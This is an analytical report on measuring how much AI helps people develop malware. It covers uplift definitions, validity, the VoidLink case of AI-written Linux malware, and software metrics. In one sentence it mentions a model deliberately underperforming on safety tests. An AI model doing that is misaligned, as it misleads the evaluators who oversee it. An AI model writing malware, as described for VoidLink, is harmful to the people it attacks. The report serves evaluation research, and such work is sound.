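# How to measure the uplift AI gives to offensive software development

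## What uplift means and what makes a measure valid

AI models that write ordinary software can also help people write malicious software. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference that access to AI makes to what a person or group achieves. AI companies have promised to watch for uplift, and some tie their safeguards to it, but it is hard to measure. Public accounts of AI-assisted malware, including those of a program named VoidLink, have often expressed the gain in lines of code, which are easy to count. Other possible measures include the time a task takes, the share of people who finish it, the cost of a working result and the harm that follows. Estimates of uplift for the same piece of work can differ by large factors depending on which measure is used.

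### Offensive software

Offensive software means programs that people build to gain, keep or use unauthorised access to computers. It covers malware (short for malicious software) and exploits. The main kinds are:

- A virus spreads by altering other programs so that they carry a copy of it.
- A worm copies itself without a user having to run anything.
- A Trojan horse looks useful and hides a malicious function.
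- Spyware secretly gathers information about a person or organisation.
- Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.
- A wiper destroys data.
- A backdoor or remote access tool lets an attacker return to a machine or control it from afar.
- A downloader fetches further malware.
- An exploit takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

The wording for three of these (*virus*, *trojan horse* and *spyware*) follows the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The kinds overlap. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tools and behaviour, lists one program that has been used as both a wiper and ransomware.

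The same catalogue lists ordinary Windows utilities, such as a command for scheduling tasks, because attackers use them too. Often a program's use, rather than its code, makes it offensive. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a voluntary code on commercial hacking tools that the UK government published, also recognises that many such tools have legitimate uses. Because of this overlap, a researcher can study how fast people build a harmless program with similar technical demands, though how well the harmless task predicts the harmful one is a separate question.

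### The four parts of uplift

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. The paper prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. The objection is fair, but "uplift" is in common use, so this report keeps the word and uses it for effects that can be zero or negative.

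*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. To quantify this increase, a researcher has to specify an actor, a task, a quality standard and a baseline.

A study of uplift should define the actor first, because the same help is worth different amounts to different people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, concluded that uplift is hard to measure until someone describes the attacker's motives and resources. A lone amateur who wants to cause a disturbance may only need to succeed once, by any route. An attacker with a particular target may need a product of a certain quantity and purity, which calls for a different task and a different measure of success. Attackers' needs differ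 in software too, where one may only need a crude tool that runs on somebody's machine and another may need a tool that works on a chosen network.

Their experiment, though it concerned biology, also shows how much the quality standard matters. Ten laboratory employees with no bench experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and an OpenAI model, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. After those who failed were allowed to try again, the totals were four and three. The estimated gain from AI is therefore 40 percentage points if only the first attempt counts, but 20 if both attempts count. With ten people, neither figure is distinguishable from chance, and staff helped participants who got stuck.

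The baseline is what the same actor would have achieved without the AI, using the other tools and sources available. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that people also use "baseline" to mean a measurement of the same participants before they receive AI. That measurement is a poor substitute because people improve with practice even without AI. A separate group is better, provided its members don't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that they may use commercial AI tools after hours.

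A study of offensive software can also overstate the uplift from AI if it only compares writing software with AI to writing it without AI. An attacker who could download or rent adequate software has a much higher baseline than one who must write everything from scratch. MITRE's catalogue, for example, includes open-source remote access tools and ransomware that its makers offer as a service.

### Whom the AI helps, and by how much

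A test of a model working alone does not measure uplift to a person. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested an early Gemini 2.0 model on 50 security challenges, of which it solved 11. Newer models do far better, but their scores still don't measure what a given person could do without the model or would do with it. Refusals can make these scores an even poorer guide to uplift. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), half of the people given AI access for hacking exercises met refusals, which slowed some of them down.

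Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the person contributed anything. If the model can finish the whole task unaided, a novice who just passes on its output gets nearly the full benefit, and the novice's own skill hardly matters.

Helping novices also has different consequences from helping experts. Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which raises the speed and scale of attacks. A skilled developer who could already build a tool, and now builds it in half the time, shows no capability uplift. The natural measure for novices is completion uplift, the rise in the share of people who finish the task. For skilled developers, it is speed uplift, which is how many times faster they complete the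 same task to the same standard with AI.

Completion uplift is usually given as a difference in percentage points, and speed uplift as a ratio. Mixing the two forms causes a lot of confusion because they can rank the same results differently. A rise in completion rate from 1% to 5% is larger as a ratio than a rise from 40% to 80% (fivefold against twofold), but smaller as a difference (4 points against 40). Among 1,000 people who try, the first rise adds 40 successes and the second adds 400, so the difference is the better measure for estimating the number of likely attackers.

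Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio throughout:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

A ratio between two scores is meaningful only if zero means none of the thing being measured, as it does for hours or finished programs. Quality grades have no such zero, so there is no basis for calling a grade of 4 twice as good as a grade of 2. Their claim that a number without units allows comparison across tasks, even where one study scores accuracy and another a subjective grade, therefore goes too far.

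The ratio also can't be calculated when nobody succeeds without AI, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a warning sign of a new capability, which is sensible if the true success rate without AI is zero, but in a small study the true rate may be higher. If none of 20 people in a control group succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. A 70% success rate with AI would then be compatible with a ratio of only 5.

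Aguirre and colleagues report uplift both in percentage points and as ratios. On the easiest of their three exercises, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically trained participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant, so they are at best weak evidence that AI helps novices more. The speed ratios also exclude participants who never finished, whereas the percentage points cover everyone who tried.

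### Validity, reliability and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the "construct", the thing it is meant to measure, such as the ability to produce working offensive software. In *Making Software Metrics Useful*, Tempero and Ralph (2026) give the example of someone who rates gardens by counting rocks, because gardens with rocks in them tend to be harder to manage. The count accurately measures the number of rocks, but as a measure of garden quality it fails what metrologists call the representation condition, which requires that when we compare two things directly, the better one also gets the better score. Tempero and Ralph think many software metrics have much the same problem.

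They recommend combining several metrics that each capture one aspect of the construct, rather than looking for a single best one. This seems right for a diffuse quality such as maintainability. Uplift is partly simpler to measure, because people can check directly whether a program meets its specification.

*Principles and Guidelines* describes two ways in which AI in particular can spoil a measure. The measure may cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier, such as writing code, and leave out other parts, such as debugging. Or AI may raise the score through something irrelevant, such as verbosity. The paper warns against confusing proxies such as lines of code, tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and time on task with the ability itself. Such confusion is common in AI testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks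 for language models and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Reliability is consistency: the same thing, measured again or by somebody else, should get about the same value. Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, write an observed value as

$$X = T + e_r + e_s$$

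where $T$ is the true value, $e_r$ is random error and $e_s$ is systematic error, which always pushes the same way. More observations average out random error. They do nothing about systematic error. A measure can also be highly reliable and still useless; Ralph and colleagues give the example of judging a project's quality by its stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which anyone can count exactly and which partly reflect popularity.

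In an uplift study, systematic error is harmless as long as it is the same with and without AI. A clock that runs 10% slow shortens both measured times by the same proportion, so their ratio is still correct. The comparison becomes biased when AI changes the error. If a model writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, a line of code no longer represents the same amount of work in the two groups. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

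Incentives can also make a measure less valid. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that monetary measures stopped working once central banks adopted them as targets, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording of the law to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Code length looks like a poor target, since a program can grow almost without limit while doing nothing new.

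The law applies only when someone is aiming at the measure. Malware authors have no reason to care how analysts score them, but the people who publish the numbers might. A security firm gets more attention for reporting a large multiple, while an AI company may prefer to report a small one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting and training on the test's own items among the ways a benchmark score can stop reflecting the underlying ability. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a model may also distort results downwards by deliberately underperforming in a safety test.

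### Four tests for a measure

These ideas come down to four questions that any proposed measure of uplift has to face.

1. Does it track the outcome? When the measure rises, the actor should be getting more of what the actor wanted, such as working tools or access to a target.
2. Does it have a real baseline? Someone needs to have observed, or at least estimated from evidence, the same task done to the same standard without AI. The task also has to be hard enough. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that if most of the control group can already finish, the study cannot find uplift even where it exists.
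3. Can it be inflated? A measure is weak if the number can grow through padding, repetition or a favourable choice of task while the result stays the same.
4. Can it be collected? The data must exist, and researchers must be able to get them safely and at a tolerable cost.

The first and last questions conflict. Ralph and colleagues describe a chain of causes running from a tool's immediate effects to the success of a whole project. We can easily measure outcomes near the start of the chain but learn little from them, while the outcomes that matter most are near the end and are often impossible to test in an experiment. For offensive software, code written is near the start and harm to victims is at the end. Much of the argument over measures is about how far along the chain it is practical to measure.

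### An invented example with three answers

In a hypothetical case, a team has a specification for a tool and a set of acceptance tests, fixed in advance, that decide whether the tool meets the specification. Without AI, the team writes 8,000 lines in 10 weeks, and the tool passes. With AI, each build takes 4 weeks and has 20,000 lines, but only half of all builds pass, and the team has to start again after a failure.

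| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per week | 800 | 5,000 | 6.25 |
| Weeks per build | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Expected weeks per accepted tool | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |

The last row follows from the pass rate. If each build has a one-in-two chance of passing, the team needs two builds on average, which take 8 weeks.

All three ratios are arithmetically correct. Lines per week rises by a factor of 6.25 because the team finishes a build in 40% of the time and the program is 2.5 times as long. The specification has not changed, so the extra length does not benefit the team, but lines per week counts it as output. Time per build removes that error but treats a failed build the same as a working one, and only time per accepted tool accounts for failure.

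The uplift of 1.25 is an average across teams. Half would finish in 4 weeks, another quarter in 8, and the remaining quarter in 12 or more, which is longer than the 10 weeks needed without AI. If the pass rate fell to 40%, the average time with AI would also be 10 weeks (4 divided by 0.4), and the average advantage would vanish. The baseline matters just as much. If only half the unaided builds passed too, and failure again meant starting over, the uplift would return to 2.5. A real team would usually repair a failed build instead of discarding it, which would put the uplift between 1.25 and 2.5.

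The figure for failed builds is the most informative and the hardest for an outsider to get, because those builds never left the team's own computers. An analyst who obtains the finished tool's source code can count its 20,000 lines and may be able to infer the 4 weeks from dates left in the files.

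## Lines of code and the VoidLink malware

VoidLink is a collection of programs for keeping long-term hidden access to Linux computers, especially cloud servers. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published in January by the security company Check Point, gives the malware's size as more than 88,000 lines of code by 4 December 2025, about a week after the date on its first plan. The researchers thought that one developer had probably built it with an AI coding assistant. The figure is an incomplete measure of uplift because the report doesn't specify which lines it includes, and nobody has observed how long the same work takes without AI.

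### Counting rules

A physical line is a line of text in a file, while a logical line is a complete instruction, however many lines of text it takes up. The code `if (ready) { open(); read(); close(); }` is one physical line as written here, but many programmers would spread it over five, with the condition, the three commands and the closing bracket on separate lines. A logical count that includes the condition and each command gives four in either layout.

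Anyone can therefore inflate a count of physical lines by reformatting the code. Reformatting affects a count of logical lines less, but logical lines are harder to count because the counting tool has to parse every language in the program, and people still have to agree on what an instruction is.

SLOC (source lines of code) usually leaves out blank lines and comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers. Including comments can greatly increase the count. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) measured the source code of 456 malware samples with cloc, a tool that counts code, comments and blank lines separately. The samples had an average of 17 comment lines for every 100 lines of code, but one of them, OmegaRAT, had 139, so including comments would make it 2.4 times as long.

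Generated files and old versions can distort a line count even more. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes leaked source code for the part of VoidLink that hides it on an infected machine. The leak included three copies of a file named vmlinux.h, which a developer can generate with one command. According to Aqua Security, a standard tool builds the file from the kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), and the result is very large because it contains every type definition the kernel uses.

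The same collection held ten successive versions of one program and six of another. It also held three variants of the main file, for different kernel generations, with 1,148, 767 and 876 lines. Adding up the variants gives 2,791 lines, while counting only the newest gives 876. The total also depends on whether it includes the old versions and the generated files.

Which lines to count depends on the question. If researchers want to know how much work a team did, they should leave out generated and copied code. If they want to know how much code a defender will have to read, they should include some of it. Either way, they should use the same rule for work done with and without AI, and tell readers what it was.

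### What the VoidLink files show

Check Point's researchers first noticed VoidLink in December 2025. Their first report, *Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 2026), attributed it to several highly skilled developers. A week later they published a different account, based on files the developer had left in an open directory on a server. These included source code, planning documents and helper files from TRAE, an AI-based programming environment. Some of the claims in this second account come directly from the files, and others are inferred.

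| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| VoidLink worked, and had more than 88,000 lines, by 4 December 2025 | A test report with that date, found among the files |
| The project began in late November | Inference; the earliest plan has the date 27 November |
| An AI model wrote most of the code | Inference from strong evidence; the code closely follows AI-written coding rules found with it |
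| One person directed the work | Inference, which the January report words as "likely" |
| The starting code was minimal, and a complete rewrite followed | Inference from an instruction file that refers to existing code |

The date has some independent support, because by then somebody had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. The line count has no independent support, and Check Point Research doesn't explain how the lines were counted, so the 88,000 could include comments, generated files or copied libraries.

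The developer's existing code is a second difficulty, because a fair account of the uplift would subtract it. The word "minimal" suggests there was little of it, but nobody has published its size.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, then reported in February 2026 that it knew of VoidLink victims dating back to September 2025, two months before the earliest recovered plan. Talos thought these attacks used version 1.0 and the recovered plans were for version 2.0. Check Point's head of malware analysis, Pedro Drimel Neto, told The Hacker News (2026) that his company had seen no evidence of use in September and could not verify activity outside its own data.

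The published evidence does not settle this disagreement. If Talos is right, the developer already had a version that worked in real attacks, and the 88,000 lines were an upgrade. Even a complete rewrite is easier than a first attempt, because the developer already knows which features are useful and which designs work.

### The 30-week plan

The recovered files include a plan of 27 November that looks like a baseline. It set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, and the project's documents later presented it as a 30-week effort. In January, the researchers noticed that VoidLink was growing much faster than this schedule implied, and on closer inspection they concluded that an AI model had written the plan.

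By March, Check Point Research was presenting the 30 weeks as the time human developers would normally need. Its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) says that what "normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort across three teams" was finished in under a week. The digest also drops the word "likely" from the claim about a single developer.

I can find no support for "normally" in either account's evidence.

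The 30-week estimate comes from a schedule written by a model, and no team has tried to build VoidLink by hand. A model that has learned from human project plans may well produce a plausible schedule, but even experienced managers' plausible schedules are often wrong, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

Even someone who accepted the plan as a baseline could calculate very different ratios from it. Thirty planned weeks against one actual week gives a ratio of 30, and the original 20-week plan gives 20. Counting three teams against one person raises the first ratio to 90. But the first week produced only an early working version of what was planned. In mid-January, nearly seven weeks after the first plan, Check Point Research described most components as close to completion. Using seven weeks instead of one lowers the ratio to about 4 for the 30-week plan and about 3 for the 20-week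 plan.

The researchers also repeated part of the work by giving the recovered specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE. The model produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This is good evidence that a model can write such code from a detailed plan, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the researchers skipped the design stage, reported no times and had nobody do the same work without AI.

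Cisco Talos researchers instead judged that a small team without an AI-based programming environment would struggle to match the reported development time of about two months. Their judgement deserves some weight because they study this kind of software. It makes a substantial time saving likely, but doesn't establish how large the saving was.

### Authorship and quality

Later analysts mostly agree that AI wrote much of VoidLink, but they differ on how much the human contributed. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), which came out before the developer's files became public knowledge, put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. Its researchers thought the author was most likely a skilled developer who supplied the architecture and security expertise and used AI for routine parts such as logging and templates.

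Elastic Security Labs found numbered rounds of fixes, decorative dividers between sections and comments that explain obvious steps, all of which its analysts associate with AI-written code. They also found signs of human testing, including builds for particular Linux versions and the long series of attempts at one component. They concluded that a person set the requirements and tested the results on real systems, while a model wrote and repaired the code.

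In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing saw less human care. The compiled program's numbered start-up phases skipped 7 and repeated 5, and it still contained its debugging messages. Downing inferred that the program had received little oversight but judged it fully functional. Both accounts can be true, since Elastic's analysts studied the hiding component and Downing studied the main program.

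For uplift, the developer's skill matters more than the number of lines, because 88,000 lines is compatible with either speed uplift or completion uplift. If Sysdig's researchers are right, AI mainly gave a capable person speed uplift. Elastic's analysts think that someone who understands the concepts, but could not write kernel code unaided, can now produce this kind of software with a model, which would be completion uplift.

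The total also counts broken code the same as working code. The list of VoidLink plugins (add-on modules) in Check Point Research's first report includes a test plugin that does nothing and another that would not work. Two port scanners on the list have identical descriptions.

### Four decades of malware source code

VoidLink is not unusually large compared with earlier malware. In the MalSource data, KINS (2011) has 89,460 lines of code and Pony2 (2013) has 89,758, and both were written without AI coding assistants.

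Calleja and colleagues collected their samples in 2015 and 2016 from virus archives, GitHub, underground forums and magazines published by malware-writing groups. They started with 516 samples and discarded the fakes and those they could not test. The remaining 456 date from 1975 to 2016 and belong to 428 families, where a family is all the versions of one malware project. Viruses make up 318 of the samples.

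Until the mid-1990s, samples rarely exceeded 1,000 lines. Most of those from 1997 to 2005 had several thousand, and many from 2007 onwards had tens of thousands. The paper describes this as growth of nearly tenfold a decade, but its fitted trend rises by only 11% a year, or a little under threefold a decade ($1.11^{10} \approx 2.8$). Tenfold growth would need about 26% a year. The size ranges fit the faster figure better, so although samples clearly grew, the rate is uncertain.

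Some of the growth comes from a change in the kinds of program. The early samples are mostly short viruses in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Later ones include remote access tools and botnets (networks of infected machines under one operator's control), which often come with web-based control panels and supporting libraries. In the 2021 blog post *The malsource dataset* (3OHA), Tapiador also calls the collection "certainly limited and biased", as is the supply of malware source code in general. The most sophisticated programs rarely leak, and the authors expect that including them would strengthen the upward trend.

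### How line counts mislead

The MalSource data include a clear case where program size doesn't track usefulness. Dexter (2012) and Alina (2013), which steal payment card data from shop tills, have 2,701 and 3,143 lines of code. SpyNet, a remote access tool from 2014, has 179,682, about 60 times as many. The extra lines wouldn't help an attacker who wants card numbers. The programs do different jobs, and their lengths don't show which job is worth more or which program does its job better.

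**Copied code.** Calleja and colleagues searched their samples for shared passages using a tool called Deckard and a second method that looked for matching text. Deckard compared the structure of the code, so it could find copies with changed names. It flagged 7,655 passages in the C and C++ samples, of which 984 were real copies, averaging 112 lines. Some copied code comes from ordinary software, such as the parts of zlib, a common compression library, in the remote access tool XtremeRAT.

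The longest shared block has 22,709 lines and appears in the worm Cairuh and the botnet program HexBot. It is a stored copy of a packer, a tool that processes a finished program to make it harder to analyse. The block is more than eight times as long as Dexter, and a developer can add it to a project with one paste. The virus Simile has 10,917 lines, and the study lists a block of exactly that length that it shares with a related virus, Metaphor. Counting both programs as new work would double the apparent output.

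Researchers can exclude exact copies from a line count if they have the originals. AI makes copied work harder to exclude, because a model can rewrite an existing tool with different code. Check Point Research notes that earlier AI-generated malware often largely mirrored open-source tools. Every line of such a program may be new even though the attacker could have downloaded an equivalent tool.

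Some programming languages need more lines than others for the same function. MalSource counted matching text only if it ran to at least 10 lines in assembly or 5 in C or C++, because a line of assembly does less. A developer can therefore finish sooner but appear less productive when measured by lines per week. If a tool takes 10 weeks and 6,000 lines to write in assembly, but 5 weeks and 2,000 lines in C, switching to C halves the time but cuts output from 600 lines a week to 400. A model could have the same effect by helping people use unfamiliar languages. VoidLink mixes Zig, C and Go, and a single total treats a line of each as equal.

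**Padding.** SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that collected information about a company's network, which the security company Huntress recovered from an attack in June. The script had multiple fallback methods and code for colourful screen output. The fallbacks may have made it more reliable, so they shouldn't all be counted as padding. The code for colours added lines without collecting any more information.

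Useful work can also make a program shorter. VoidLink's first-stage loader, the small program that fetches the rest, is only 9 kilobytes, and Sysdig's researchers think this was deliberate because small files attract less scrutiny. If output is measured as net lines added, a developer who spends a day halving such a program has negative output. Counting deleted lines as output too avoids this, but it rewards people for rewriting the same file repeatedly.

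Similar worries apply to legitimate software. Engineering Enablement's *AI and productivity* (2025) reports a discussion in which researchers from Microsoft, Google and GitHub warned against measuring AI's impact by lines of code. They pointed out that AI readily produces a lot of code, whether or not the code is useful.

### When line counts are useful

Counting lines of code takes little effort, and two analysts who run the same tool with the same settings on the same files will get the same number. Counting requires only the source code, which is an advantage with malware because its authors seldom take part in studies. Estimators can also use the count in formulas such as COCOMO (the Constructive Cost Model), which convert code size into months of work, though any error in the count carries over into the estimate.

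Calleja and colleagues know that people often misuse software metrics, for instance to judge programmers' performance, but they defend using them because they are interested in relative values and trends, not the accuracy of any absolute figure. For scale, they measured nine open-source programs in the same way. SpyNet is longer than both Snort, which detects network intrusions and has 46,526 lines, and Bash, which runs typed commands and has 160,890.

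This is a good defence of their study. Malware grew from under 1,000 lines to tens of thousands, and a twofold error in some of the counts would not hide a change that large. But the uplift from AI may be only twofold, and an error of that size could then create or hide the whole effect. Comparing relative values also doesn't correct the bias introduced when AI writes longer code for the same function.

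Line counts are still worth recording in an uplift trial as a description of the code. If both groups build the same tool to the same standard, the counts show how much longer the AI-assisted versions are. But they are a poor score for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a model can generate thousands of lines that do not run.

A line count can also be evidence of how a program was produced. VoidLink's 88,000 lines in seven days average nearly nine lines a minute, around the clock. One person could not have typed that much, so if the dates and the total are roughly right, most of the code came from a model, from copying or from work that began earlier.

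## Function points and complexity scores

The same program can be written in few or many lines, so software engineers have looked for measures that depend less on coding style. Function points measure what a program does for its users, and complexity scores measure how intricate its code is. Studies of malware source code report both alongside line counts, and the three measures mostly agree. Much of that agreement arises because the researchers calculated function points from line counts, and complexity scores tend to rise with length.

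### How to count function points

Allan Albrecht developed function points at IBM in the late 1970s. An analyst reads a program's specification, lists five kinds of element, rates each one low, average or high according to how much data it involves, and adds up the weights. Hira (2020), in *Calibrating COCOMO® II for Functional Size Metrics*, gives the weights used by the International Function Point Users Group:

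| Element | Meaning | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External input | Data comes in and changes what the program stores | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| External output | The program sends out results it has calculated | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| External inquiry | The program looks up stored data and shows it | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Internal logical file | A group of data that the program maintains | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| External interface file | A group of data that another program maintains | 5 | 7 | 10 |

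Suppose a small library wants a program to keep track of its books. The count might go like this:

| Part of the program | Element | Data involved | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book records | Internal logical file | 6 fields | Low | 7 |
| Member list from another program | External interface file | 3 fields | Low | 5 |
| Add a book | External input | 4 fields, 1 file | Low | 3 |
| Record a loan | External input | 2 fields, 2 files | Low | 3 |
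| Look up a book | External inquiry | 4 fields, 1 file | Low | 3 |
| List overdue books and fines | External output | 7 fields, 2 files | Average | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | **26** |

The overdue list has average complexity because it has between 6 and 19 fields and uses two files. The total is 26 whether the programmer needs 300 lines or 3,000, and comments or colourful screen output don't change it.

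COSMIC, a newer method, counts movements of data. It gives one point each time a group of data enters the program, leaves it, or moves to or from storage. Recording a loan scores five points: the loan details enter, the program reads the book's record and the member's record, writes the updated book record, and sends a confirmation. COSMIC doesn't limit the points an operation can earn, whereas an external input earns at most 6 function points, however much data it handles.

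According to Hira, function points work best for business systems that mainly store and retrieve data, while COSMIC also suits embedded, real-time and web software. The difference matters for malware, much of which is closer to system software than to a library catalogue. But neither method measures the difficulty of algorithms. The library's overdue list would be worth 5 points whether the fines were calculated with one multiplication or an elaborate formula. A program that hides files from an administrator may be hard to write but move very little data, which would give it a low COSMIC score.

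### Function points calculated from lines

The MalSource study includes function points for all 456 of its malware samples, which looks like a second, independent measure of how malware has grown. It isn't independent. Calleja and colleagues didn't count inputs, outputs and files. They took the number of lines in each programming language and divided it by a published average for lines per function point:

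$$FP = \sum_{l} \frac{S_l}{k_l}$$

Here $S_l$ is the number of lines in language $l$, and $k_l$ is the average for that language. Estimators call this kind of conversion backfiring. It gives the shell program Bash 2,265.35 function points. A real count could not produce a fractional total, because all the weights are whole numbers.

Backfiring roughly corrects for language. The study's fitted trend for function points rises by 13% a year, compared with 11% for lines of code. Backfiring uses only line counts and languages as inputs, so the difference must come from changes in the languages malware writers used, chiefly the move away from assembly, which needs more lines per function point.

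The same correction can also be mistaken for a finding about what programs do. SpyNet is longer than Bash but has fewer function points (2,028). This reversal comes entirely from the language table. Nobody compared what the two programs do, so it is not evidence that Bash does more with less code.

Backfiring is even worse for measuring uplift, because it counts padding in the code as extra function points. In the invented example from the first section, a team writes a tool in 8,000 lines over 10 weeks without AI, or in 20,000 lines over 4 weeks with it. Suppose the tool's specification is worth 100 function points. Counting from the specification gives 10 points a week without AI and 25 with it, an uplift of 2.5, which matches the saving in time per build. Backfiring at 80 lines per point gives the longer version 250 points, or 62.5 a week. The uplift is then 6.25, the same as when output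 is measured in lines per week.

Converting function points to lines of code also loses accuracy. Hira adapted an effort-estimation model to use function points directly, and its estimates fell within 25% of the actual effort 68% of the time. None of the alternatives she tested, which included converting function points to lines first, came that close more than 36% of the time.

A larger malware dataset probably has the same problem. In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected 6,032 Windows malware specimens from GitHub. They describe function points as a measure of functionality but do not explain how they counted them. The specimens average 5,721 lines and 57 function points, and the paper gives averages of 6,567 and 66 for MalSource. Both pairs of averages give almost exactly 100 lines per point, which strongly suggests that the function points were converted from line counts.

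### Cyclomatic complexity

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976 as a measure of how many independent routes there are through a piece of code. To calculate it, a tool draws the code as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow (an "edge") wherever one step can follow another. The formula is

$$CC = E - N + 2P$$

where $E$ is the number of edges, $N$ the number of nodes, and $P$ the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. The library program might calculate a fine of 10 cents a day, up to 500 cents, as follows:

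```
A   fine = 0
B   while days_late > 0:
C       fine = fine + 10; days_late = days_late - 1
D   if fine > 500:
E       fine = 500
F   print(fine)
```

The graph has six nodes, A to F, and seven edges: A to B, B to C, C back to B, B to D, D to E, D to F, and E to F. Its complexity is therefore 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. Counting the decisions, here B and D, and adding one gives the same answer more quickly.

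A programmer could instead print the smaller of 500 and ten times the number of days. This gives the same fine for any overdue book, but it has no loop or branch, so its complexity is 1. Cyclomatic complexity thus depends on how a programmer solves a problem, and is a poor measure of how much the solution does.

### Halstead volume and the maintainability index

Halstead volume treats code as a string of symbols. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `+`, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. If a program contains $n$ different symbols and uses them $M$ times in total, its volume is

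$$V = M \log_2 n$$

The instruction `fine = fine + 10` uses five symbols, four of them distinct, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. The total number of symbols grows with every line, so volume is close to a measure of length.

The maintainability index combines volume, complexity and lines in one score, which is supposed to indicate how easily programmers can understand and change the code. Microsoft's Visual Studio uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which higher is better:

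$$MI = \max\left(0,\ 100 \times \frac{171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2 \ln L}{171}\right)$$

$G$ is the cyclomatic complexity and $L$ is the number of lines. A module with 50 lines, a volume of 1,000 and a complexity of 5 scores about 41. Doubling its complexity lowers the score by 0.7 points, while doubling both its lines and its volume lowers it by 8.7, so the index mostly measures size.

Calleja and colleagues had no volume figures for their malware, so they left that term out, arguing that it contributes the least. In the example above, however, volume lowers the score by 21 points, while complexity lowers it by less than one. Their scores are therefore considerably too high by the usual standard. Only 15 of their samples fell below Visual Studio's warning level of 20, but this is weak evidence that malware is easy to maintain.

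### Do complexity scores measure anything besides size?

Longer code tends to contain more faults, and also more branches, symbols and functions. A score based on any of these will therefore predict faults even if only length matters. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested for this in a telecommunications system with 174 C++ classes (units that bundle data with the functions that use it).

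In one study, three complexity scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.88 with lines of code. Four scores predicted which classes would have faults. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in the number of functions a class added was associated with 1.98 times the odds of a fault. When the researchers added lines of code to the model, that odds ratio fell to 0.97, effectively no relationship. None of the other scores predicted faults after this adjustment.

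The two older measures also track length closely. Entropic Thoughts' *Lines of code are useful* summarises a 2007 study of more than 70,000 small C programs, in which the correlation with lines of code was 0.78 for cyclomatic complexity and 0.82 for Halstead volume. Lalouche (2017) reduced a large set of metrics to a few independent components and found that only the size component carried over from one project to another.

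A measure of code can seem to predict an outcome only because it tracks length. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examines what predicts how long a line survives before somebody changes it. A measure of how varied the line's text is seemed to matter, but the logarithm of the line's length explained 75.2% of the variation in that measure, and what remained after adjusting for length had no effect.

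Some researchers think the critics have gone too far. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Debate*, analysed about 730,000 Java methods (single functions) from 47 projects. They reproduced the critics' result and showed that the usual remedy, dividing a score by the number of lines, doesn't work. A one-line method with a single decision has a complexity of 2, or 200 per 100 lines, so very short methods look far more complex than they are. But all seven scores they tested improved predictions that already used length. Adding a readability score, for instance, improved the fit of a model predicting the number of revisions by at least 10% in more than 80% of the projects.

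This is good evidence that length isn't the only thing that matters when the unit is a single method. It doesn't contradict El Emam and colleagues, who studied faults in whole classes. The maintainability index performed best, but its formula includes lines of code and volume, so size may still explain part of its success.

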